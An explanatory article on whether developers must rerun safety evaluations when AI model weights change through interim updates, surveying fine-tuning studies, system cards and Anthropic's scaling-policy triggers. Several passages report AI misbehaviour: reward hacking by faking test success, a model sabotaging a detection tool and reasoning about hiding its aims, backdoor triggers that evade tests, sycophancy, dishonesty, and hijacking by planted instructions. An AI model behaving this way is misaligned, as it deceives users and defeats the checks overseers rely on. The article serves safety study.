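# Interim model updates and repeating safety evaluations when a model's weights change

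## What an interim update changes and what a safety evaluation measures

An interim update is a new version of an AI model that its developer makes by training an existing model further. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release updates several times a year. Before a release, they run safety evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone do serious harm and how it behaves towards its users. The results describe the model as it was when tested. Further training changes the model, so the developer has to work out which of the old results still hold, and rerunning every test for every version takes time and money.

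### From pre-training to a released version

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. The procedure takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, they start random, and a program runs the model over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise *p*, the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p* over the whole text. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

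Post-training covers all the training that follows. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same arithmetic on a smaller collection of exemplary answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish report on GPT-6.2, OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and the models learn to write out a long chain of thought and catch their own mistakes before they answer. Most of how a model behaves toward users, including what it refuses to do, comes from post-training.

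During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called snapshots or checkpoints. Testing often starts on a snapshot because the final weights do not exist yet. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update to that model, gives hacking results for "near-final, representative checkpoints" rather than the released weights.

A developer can start an interim update from the released weights, from an earlier snapshot, or from the base model, redoing the post-training with new data. All three options leave the pre-training unchanged. The update may change billions of weights even when the training had one narrow purpose, such as a friendlier tone. Nobody can yet tell from the weight changes alone which behaviours have changed, so the developer has to test the new model to find out.

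### Two kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures the best performance testers can get from a model. One that OpenAI used in August has 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, written by virologists for the organisation SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and both models it tested scored higher.

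A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks test models with difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT use and report the share of responses that did not break the company's content policy. A score of 0.96 means that 4% of responses in these hard cases broke the policy. The score does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI picked cases that its existing models handled badly.

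Another of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind making a biological threat, and models sometimes refuse to answer them. A behaviour evaluation would count a refusal as a success, but in a capability evaluation it hides knowledge that someone can still get by working round the refusal. OpenAI therefore also calculates the score with every refusal counted as correct, and both August models exceeded the expert baseline of 80% on that score.

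Refusals are one of a developer's safeguards against misuse. They are trained into the model's weights, while other safeguards operate outside the model, including classifiers that screen conversations, limits on who may use certain functions, and action against abusive accounts. OpenAI runs its content tests with these outside safeguards switched off, so the scores reflect the weights alone, not what users will encounter. In August, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor in every content category except gore and sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI relies on an extra filter outside the model to keep graphic material from users.

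An update's reference version is the version the developer compares it with, and a regression is a worse result than the reference version's on a safety measure. The August Sol replaced a different model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in everyday chat, so OpenAI compared it with the June version of that model in most behaviour tests. For the danger ratings, OpenAI used the earlier GPT-5.6 models as the reference. An update can therefore have more than one reference version, and it may look better against one than against another.

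Developers publish all this in a system card, a document that reports a model's evaluations and safeguards. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes training data, internal use, threat models, and tests in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. For an update, a developer may publish only an addendum to an earlier card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has a three-sentence section on dangerous capabilities, which gives the model's rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. GPT-5.1 kept GPT-5's High rating for biology and chemistry, and OpenAI judged from near-final snapshots that it had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in hacking or AI self-improvement.

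### Changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can quickly change a model's behaviour without any training by editing the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation. A new line in it can make a model with the same weights blunter or more cautious.

Changes to routing are less visible, but they can change how often a system gives bad answers even when no model's weights change. GPT-5.1 Auto sends each question to one of two models, Instant or Thinking, depending on which suits it better. Suppose one model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and the other 3% (invented figures). The overall rate is 1.4% if the router sends 80% of questions to the first model, and 2% if it sends half. OpenAI also mentions routing to "specific safer models" as a possible remedy when sensitive conversations go badly, so the router can itself be a safeguard.

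Reasoning effort is the amount of computing a model uses on a question before it answers. Since August 2026, paying ChatGPT users have set it with a slider. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two other options that came with the GPT-5.6 models, a "max" setting for longer reasoning and an "ultra" mode that runs several copies in parallel. Sometimes the weights are sound, but a fault in the software that runs them, such as rounding numbers too coarsely or dropping part of the conversation, makes the model look worse than it is.

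A user who notices that ChatGPT has changed cannot tell whether it has new weights or a new prompt, and developers often ship both together. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to everyday chat in October 2026, it also introduced an interface that builds charts and buttons into replies and let the models start answering before they had finished reasoning, according to am730's *OpenAI推ChatGPT-6對話模型Sol與Luna Intelligent UI支援邊思考邊作答*. Comparing ChatGPT before and after that release measures the combined effect of all these changes, so a test must hold the prompt and settings fixed to isolate the effect of the weights.

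If a model's weights stay the same, an earlier test is still a test of that model, but only at the settings the testers used. A mode like "ultra" may go beyond those settings. Once the weights change, every earlier result becomes a carried-over result, meaning that the developer relies on it without having measured it on the version in use.

### Why version names are a poor guide

A model's name often doesn't show whether its weights have changed. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ordinary ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and its professional product ChatGPT Work kept running the version from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July. Two sets of weights were then in use under one name, and the August card distinguishes them only as "July" and "August". On prompts about biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses, the July version responded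 safely 91.1% of the time and the August version 94.5%. OpenAI calls this "on par", which is fair for most purposes, but the share of failures fell from 8.9% to 5.5%.

In the PDF of the August card, OpenAI lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant: the original, a May update and a June update. On prompts about violent wrongdoing, they scored 0.913, 0.959 and 0.967, while the older GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.901. The score therefore rose by 0.012 from 5.3 to the original 5.5, then by 0.054 over two updates that didn't change the version number. For non-violent wrongdoing, the corresponding gains were 0.023 and 0.030. OpenAI warns that such scores vary somewhat from run to run, but anyone who retested only when the version number changed would have missed the larger gain in both categories.

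The same confusion arose with GPT-6. In September, Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) noted that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were not yet available in everyday chat. Two weeks later, versions tuned for chat appeared under the same two names, with their own card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI's index page, *Deployment safety*, also lists an addendum for GPT-6 Luna that is distinguished only by its date, 29 October. GPT-6.1 Terra has a new number and a different name from the flagship GPT-6 Astra, yet its safety document is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

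OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Six days later it released a chat model built on GPT-6.2 Sol and called simply "GPT-6.2" (Mynavi News, 2026, *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化*). Geekweek reports that this chat model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, but OpenAI's own card puts Astra at that level and Sol below it. It seems likelier that the report mixed up two models with nearly the same name than that tuning for chat raised the model to High, which would be surprising.

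### What lies under the number

The size of a version number also doesn't show whether a release has a new base model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls a release ending in .6 "a next-generation model". Neither the August card, which describes the training data in general terms, nor the GPT-5.1 addendum names a base model.

*GPT-5.5* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a set of personal launch notes, describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first new pre-training run since GPT-4.5. This is weak evidence, because the notes draw on newsletters as well as OpenAI's announcement. If the claim is right, GPT-5 used an older base model despite its new whole version number, and the new base model arrived in the middle of the series. In the passages cited here, OpenAI's published cards don't confirm a new pre-training run for any of the releases below, and for all of them except GPT-5.5, whether there was one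 is best treated as undisclosed.

Little time separates one version from the next. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* gives the dates for the first GPT-5 models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the September debut of GPT-6 Astra, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports the step to GPT-6.1 Sol a few weeks later.

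| Date | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 3 October 2025 (from its label) | GPT-5 Instant, "oct3" version | OpenAI |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | OpenAI |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | bayesiansapien |
| May and June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, two updates | OpenAI |
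| 9 July 2026 (preview 26 June) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | OpenAI |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Axios |
| By 23 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna for Work and Codex | Help Net Security |
| A few weeks after Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Webtekno |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna for chat | OpenAI |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI |
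| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, further update | OpenAI |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Rojas |
| 23 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 for chat | Mynavi News |

Excluding GPT-6.1 Sol, which has no exact date here, nine releases fall between 9 July and 23 November 2026, or about one every 17 days. OpenAI could have had more than 17 days to test each one, because work on several models can overlap. Still, OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and hardening the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, and the August version came only four weeks after the July card. Repeating all of this work for every release in the table would leave little time between rounds.

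### Can it do more harm, and does it behave worse?

Every update raises these two questions, whether or not a policy or law counts it as a new model. In the GPT-6.2 card, the answers to both were uncomfortable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's newsletter review of the card, quotes OpenAI as stating that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found that Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, meaning that users could more often talk them out of a refusal, and before release it adjusted what they refuse.

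The two answers can also differ. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol kept the July version's danger ratings, so little had changed on the first question. On the second, it did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and released the update while continuing to investigate the discrepancy.

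## How further training can undo earlier safety results

A safety result applies only to the weights that were tested, because a model does not store safe behaviour separately from its other abilities. The weights that produce a refusal also help the model write code and summarise emails. Training a model to write better code changes whichever weights improve the code, and this can also change the model's refusals or honesty. Researchers have shown this in experiments since 2023, and some developers' own documents show it between released versions.

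### Refusals erode under ordinary training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that refused almost every harmful request, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, for one pass through the data. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited, and GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The increases after training on Dolly were slightly smaller, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama.

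Fine-tuning lowers the average of −log *p*, as pre-training does, but only over the exemplary answers in the new data. If those data contain no harmful requests, a change that ruins the model's refusals does not in itself raise this average, so the training program does nothing to prevent it.

Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data is the obvious remedy, but it only partly worked when Qi and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Fine-tuning without safety examples raised the rate of worst-rated answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, which is still about four times the original rate. They suggest that the original refusals came from reinforcement learning, which a few hundred extra examples may not replace.

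In the more recent *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested more models. They fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data from up to five fields, again with one pass through the data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven safety tests. The table gives the change in this average in percentage points.

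| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. Lexsi Labs employees wrote the paper, which presents repair software that the company publishes. Each figure comes from a single run, so changes of a point or less mean nothing, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. The effect of training on code was the hardest to predict. It left Qwen3-4B's refusal rate unchanged but cut Llama-3.2-3B's from 78% to 14%.

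Refusals can also disappear very quickly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gathers earlier experiments that show this. In one, refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights. In others, models stayed stable for several steps and then failed fast. These results contradict the paper's mathematical null model, in which training on an unrelated task moves the weights in directions that have little to do with safety, so any harm builds up slowly and smoothly. A developer who tests a snapshot early in an update and finds refusals intact therefore can't assume they will be intact at the end.

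Choosing training data carefully can reduce the damage to a model's safety, but may not prevent it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest "gradient conflict", meaning those that pull the weights least against the direction that preserves refusals. This did less harm than training on 100 random examples, but the share of harmful prompts in their benchmark that succeeded still rose from zero to more than 52%.

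Researchers have not settled why refusals are so fragile. Seth and colleagues describe one popular account, in which refusals depend on a few directions in weight space that broad training overwrites. They also cite work that disputes this account because weight changes for safety and for ability don't separate cleanly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposals, such as a "safe basin", a region of possible weights where the model behaves well but which further training can push it out of. These accounts differ on how a developer might repair a model, but on any of them, an old refusal score is little evidence of how a model with new weights will behave.

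### What one test finds, another may miss

Studies disagree about how much further training harms safety, so a developer who reads only one may think the question is more settled than it is. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned for medicine by others. On one of its two measures of unsafe behaviour, the original scored 1.6 and a version called UltraMedical scored 61.2. Another medical version scored only 4.8, so medical training need not do much harm. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical consistently improved safety, while three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, got worse. The two studies used different prompts and may have tested UltraMedical models of different sizes.

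Part of the disagreement is noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council found surprisingly large swings in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the choice of benchmark and of the model that grades the answers. In the experiment by Seth and colleagues, for example, the same Llama-3.1-8B model, after medical training, refused 79.5% of the time on the HarmBench test and 22.1% of the time on AdvBench.

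A general safety test can also look reassuring when the damage is in the field the model was fine-tuned for. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that a busy developer might accept. But when prompts pushed it to break fair-lending rules, 95.8% of its answers gave biased reasons, such as the applicant's sex or religion, up from 66.7% before fine-tuning. The original model had refused only 8.3% of those prompts, so fine-tuning worsened an existing weakness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise found a change in only a few dimensions of a model's behaviour, which a single overall score would have missed.

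### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The data contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions they had selected, none of them about code, and it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

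Two controls in "Emergent Misalignment" help show what a developer should look for. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another model stayed normal when it was trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The code alone can't explain the difference, which seems to depend on whether the code implies that the assistant is harming a trusting user or helping to teach.

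The effect has been reproduced, but its strength varies. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, compared with 20% on the selected ones. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They reached rates of up to 40%, and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. OpenAI's researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. Another result from Betley and colleagues is more troubling for retesting. They added a trigger phrase to the training data, and the resulting model misbehaved when the phrase appeared in the prompt but seemed normal otherwise, so it would have passed a safety test that left the phrase out.

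No sensible developer would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code, but reinforcement learning can produce something similar by accident. This happens through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by fooling the grader instead of doing the task. In programming tasks, for example, a model can end the program early with a signal that means "success", so that tests that never ran seem to have passed.

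In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents that described reward hacking tricks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the tricks worked. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses.

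Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training using chat conversations. The model behaved well again in chat but kept misbehaving when it acted as an agent, using tools and editing files. A developer who had retested only the chat behaviour would have concluded that the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. It cheated as much as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This matches the classroom control in the study by Betley and colleagues, where training on the same code did not cause wider misbehaviour if the user had asked for the code.

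This experiment is closer to a real update than the insecure-code experiment, because it used Anthropic's own tasks and training method. But it's still a constructed case in which the researchers supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the 12% figure doesn't estimate how often a commercial update goes wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who finds reward hacking in a training run has reason to repeat behaviour tests far outside programming.

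### When one improvement costs another

Training that undoes earlier safety results has often still achieved the improvement the developer wanted. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to answer more warmly. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on several tasks, and they agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad. The problem also occurs outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively agreeable.

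Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can also make it less safe. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model follows system prompts more reliably than earlier ones and that, as a side effect, it also follows system prompts that encourage misuse. In xAI's tests with such prompts, the violation rate was 0.20 for the earlier Grok 4.1 and 0.32 for Grok 4.20. In AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text planted in a tool's output can hijack the model, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20 and at most 5% of the time against Grok 4.1. xAI doesn't explain this rise or state whether the settings were the same, but a model that is better at following instructions might well be better at following planted ones.

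Safety fixes can also undo earlier safety results. Seth and colleagues tried several methods for restoring the refusals that their fine-tuning had removed. One of them, SCRUB, reduced the model's score on a school mathematics test to zero. Another raised a model's refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, far above the 78.1% it had before any fine-tuning. This rate counts refusals of harmful requests, so it doesn't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses nearly everything. Repairing a regression changes the weights again, so the results from before the repair become carried-over results too.

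### Measured changes between released models

The cleanest way to see how training affects safety in practice is to give the same prompts to old and new versions of models that companies have released. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave models 726 hostile prompts, half of which included images, and had people rate the answers for harm. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from roughly 4–7% for GPT-4o to 26–27% for GPT-5, and from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19–20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

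Those figures need caution because they don't match the paper's summary, which gives increases of only 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and a decrease for GPT on text-only prompts, where the reported rates show a large increase. Both sets of numbers show that the two families got worse overall, but the size of the increase differs. The newer GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer flat refusals. A model that tries to answer part of a delicate question has more chances to write something that a rater marks as mildly harmful, so some of the increase may reflect a deliberate change of policy.

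Safety has both fallen and risen between generations of Google's open Gemma models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find attacks on four generations. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4, with only three runs per model. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Replaying attacks that worked on an earlier model will therefore tend to make a new model look safe whether or not it is.

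All these comparisons are between model generations, which differ in many more ways than a model and its interim update would. The closest public case to an interim update is Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025 as an update to Grok 4 with more natural conversation. xAI doesn't disclose whether the two share a base model.

xAI reported higher rates of dishonesty and sycophancy for Grok 4.1 than for Grok 4. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 0.43 and a sycophancy rate of 0.07. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dishonesty is 0.49 and sycophancy is 0.19 when the model reasons before answering, and they are 0.46 and 0.23 when it doesn't. xAI measured dishonesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The model first answers in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. Testers separately ask what it believes, and count a lie if the first answer contradicts a belief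 the model holds consistently. To measure sycophancy, xAI asked the model questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen.

The rise in dishonesty from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 is weak evidence about the weights. Grok 4's main safeguard against lying was an instruction in the system prompt, and its reported rate seems to include the effect of that instruction. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with whatever system prompt its product used at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a few sentences telling that model to be truthful cut its dishonesty rate from 0.47 to 0.21. That drop of 0.26 is much larger than the rise of 0.03 to 0.06 between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, xAI had set itself a limit of 50% on this test. Grok 4.1 came in one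 point below the limit, and a small edit to the prompt could create or remove that margin.

Sycophancy rose much more, to between about 2.7 and 3.3 times the old rate. The prompt might also explain some of that rise, since xAI says Grok 4's prompt lowered the model's sycophancy. xAI produced better evidence in April 2026 by running all three models through the same automated audit, in which a tool builds scenarios to bring out a particular behaviour.

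| Behaviour, as a share of test scenarios | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Helps with misuse as an agent | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Agrees with a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Works against the user | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Works against xAI | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on misuse and delusions and about the same on sabotage.

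 The later Grok 4.20 reversed most of the regression.

The cause is uncertain. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* notes that the update also scored highest on a test of emotional intelligence, and suggests that the empathy and flattery may have come together. That fits the experiment on warmth, but nobody outside xAI has tested this explanation on Grok. xAI reports that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that the training worked, but doesn't comment on the increase in sycophancy. Other parts of the training could have increased sycophancy by more than this training reduced it.

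Meanwhile, the model's dangerous capabilities barely changed. Its score went from 0.60 to 0.61 on a virology test and from 0.43 to 0.39 on a set of hacking challenges. A developer who had repeated only the capability evaluations would have concluded that Grok 4.1 was much the same model.

### How large a shift to expect

Many updated models score about the same as their predecessors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was nearly unchanged from its predecessor, and the two 2026 updates to GPT-5.5 Instant improved its refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* shows mostly small changes from Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of harmful requests, down from 1.10%, and 0.84% of self-harm requests, up from 0.50%. Its dishonesty rate nearly tripled, but only from 0.67% to 1.90%, on a version of MASK graded more leniently than in the earlier cards. But the jailbreak success rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04%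 on one test and rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on another.

Most laboratory fine-tunes are harsher than a typical update in that they contain no safety data. A developer normally keeps safety training in the mix, tests the model along the way and corrects the problems it finds. Researchers also have more reason to publish a collapse in safety than a result showing no change. But a developer's update may involve far more training than one pass over a few thousand examples, and it often includes reinforcement learning, which carries its own risk of reward hacking. The experiments are therefore useful for learning how updates can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

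These findings also give some idea of which updates deserve the most suspicion. Updates with little or no safety data are obvious candidates, as are those that train the model to be more agreeable or obedient, because those aims directly affect sycophancy and refusals. General instruction data did more damage than mathematics data in every model that Seth and colleagues tested, and Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches generally made things worse. Signs of reward hacking during training are also a strong reason for suspicion.

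Harmless training data and steady performance at the model's main job don't guarantee that the model is still safe. When Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations, its score on medical exam questions held, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell by 29.5 points. Effects also vary between models. The same kind of code training left one model's refusals unchanged and removed most of another's. A developer can therefore use the type of training data and the model's task performance to decide where to test hardest, but not as grounds to skip testing.

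## Deciding whether an update counts as a new model

Further training can unintentionally change a model's refusals, honesty or sycophancy, which is a good reason to retest whenever its weights change. But developers' policies and the laws on advanced models require a new report or full assessment only when an update meets certain conditions, called triggers. If an update meets none of them, the developer may rely on older results to release it.

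Some rules for deciding whether an update counts as a new model depend on how much better the model performs, some on how many months have passed, and some on how the developer made the model. The same update can therefore count as a new model under one rule but not another. The developer nearly always applies the rule to its own model, often before running the tests that would show whether the update qualifies.

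### Four times the effective compute, or six months

Anthropic wrote one of the most exact triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is version 2.2 of the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under it, Anthropic had to run a full assessment of dangerous capabilities when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through one. Either of two conditions was enough:

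- The model showed a gain of at least 4× in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky fields.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out the model's abilities had accumulated.

If neither condition was met, the policy required no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a full assessment.

Anthropic measured the six-month interval in calendar time because it had no metric for how much the model gained from improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better software around it. An unchanged model could therefore come due for a new assessment, which makes sense because people may have learned to get more out of the same weights.

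Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the update met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, released in May, and that Anthropic ran some tests voluntarily. The compliance section gives no figure for effective compute, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement on that condition.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic doubled it to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its last round of testing under the old rule finished three days late.

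An interval like this needs a safety margin. The original policy called for evaluations that would give warning while a model was still a factor of 6 below a dangerous level of capability. If the next test comes after a gain of at most 4×, the model will still be below that level by a factor of at least 1.5 (6/4), so it can't reach it unnoticed between tests.

The argument works only if evaluations can measure such margins. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the 6× margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict margins with confidence. The new version of its policy dropped the fixed margin and required informal forecasts of how much the model might improve before the next round of testing.

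### What effective compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It understates progress because better algorithms improve performance without more operations. Effective compute corrects for this by expressing improvements in performance as increases in training compute. Anthropic defines an effective compute gain of *K* as the improvement that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by *K*.

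Suppose a developer trains a series of models by the same method with more and more compute, *C*. Their loss, the average of −log *p* from pre-training, falls along a curve:

*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

If the baseline model has loss *L*₀ and the new one has loss *L*₁, then *L*₀/*L*₁ = *K*^*b*, and the gain in effective compute is

*K* = (*L*₀/*L*₁)^(1/*b*)

If *b* = 0.05, an invented value, a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.866 gives *K* = 4. *K* is the same whether the developer used four times the compute or twice the compute with an algorithm twice as efficient.

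Because 1/*b* is 20, a small error in the loss produces a large error in *K*. In the same example, if the true loss is 1.876 instead of 1.866, the gain is about 3.6×, and Anthropic would not have needed a full assessment on this ground. If the true loss is 1.856, the gain is about 4.5×.

Post-training makes the measurement even harder. The curve describes pre-trained models, and Anthropic's definition refers to "a pretrained model". Reinforcement learning doesn't aim to predict text, so it can make a model much better at programming while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. The developer has to use task scores instead. Those scores depend on the prompt, the tools and the reasoning effort, and a test can't show a large gain if models already score close to the maximum.

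The gains from post-training are also uneven. Suppose reinforcement learning improves a model's coding as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but leaves its biology unchanged. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale with equal weights gives √10, or about 3.2×, which is below the trigger. Giving coding two thirds of the weight yields 10^(2/3), or about 4.6×, which is above it, so the choice of weights determines whether a full assessment takes place. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets covering fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

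A developer also can't rely on the number of operations used to train the update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A count of operations would miss the updates that gain the most from a little training. A rule based on dates is cruder than either measure, but it is easier to agree on when it applies.

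### What replaced the 4× rule

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, no longer uses effective compute to decide which models need a closer look. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model in public use on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication, and certain models that only employees use. Anthropic says it won't publish a report with each new model.

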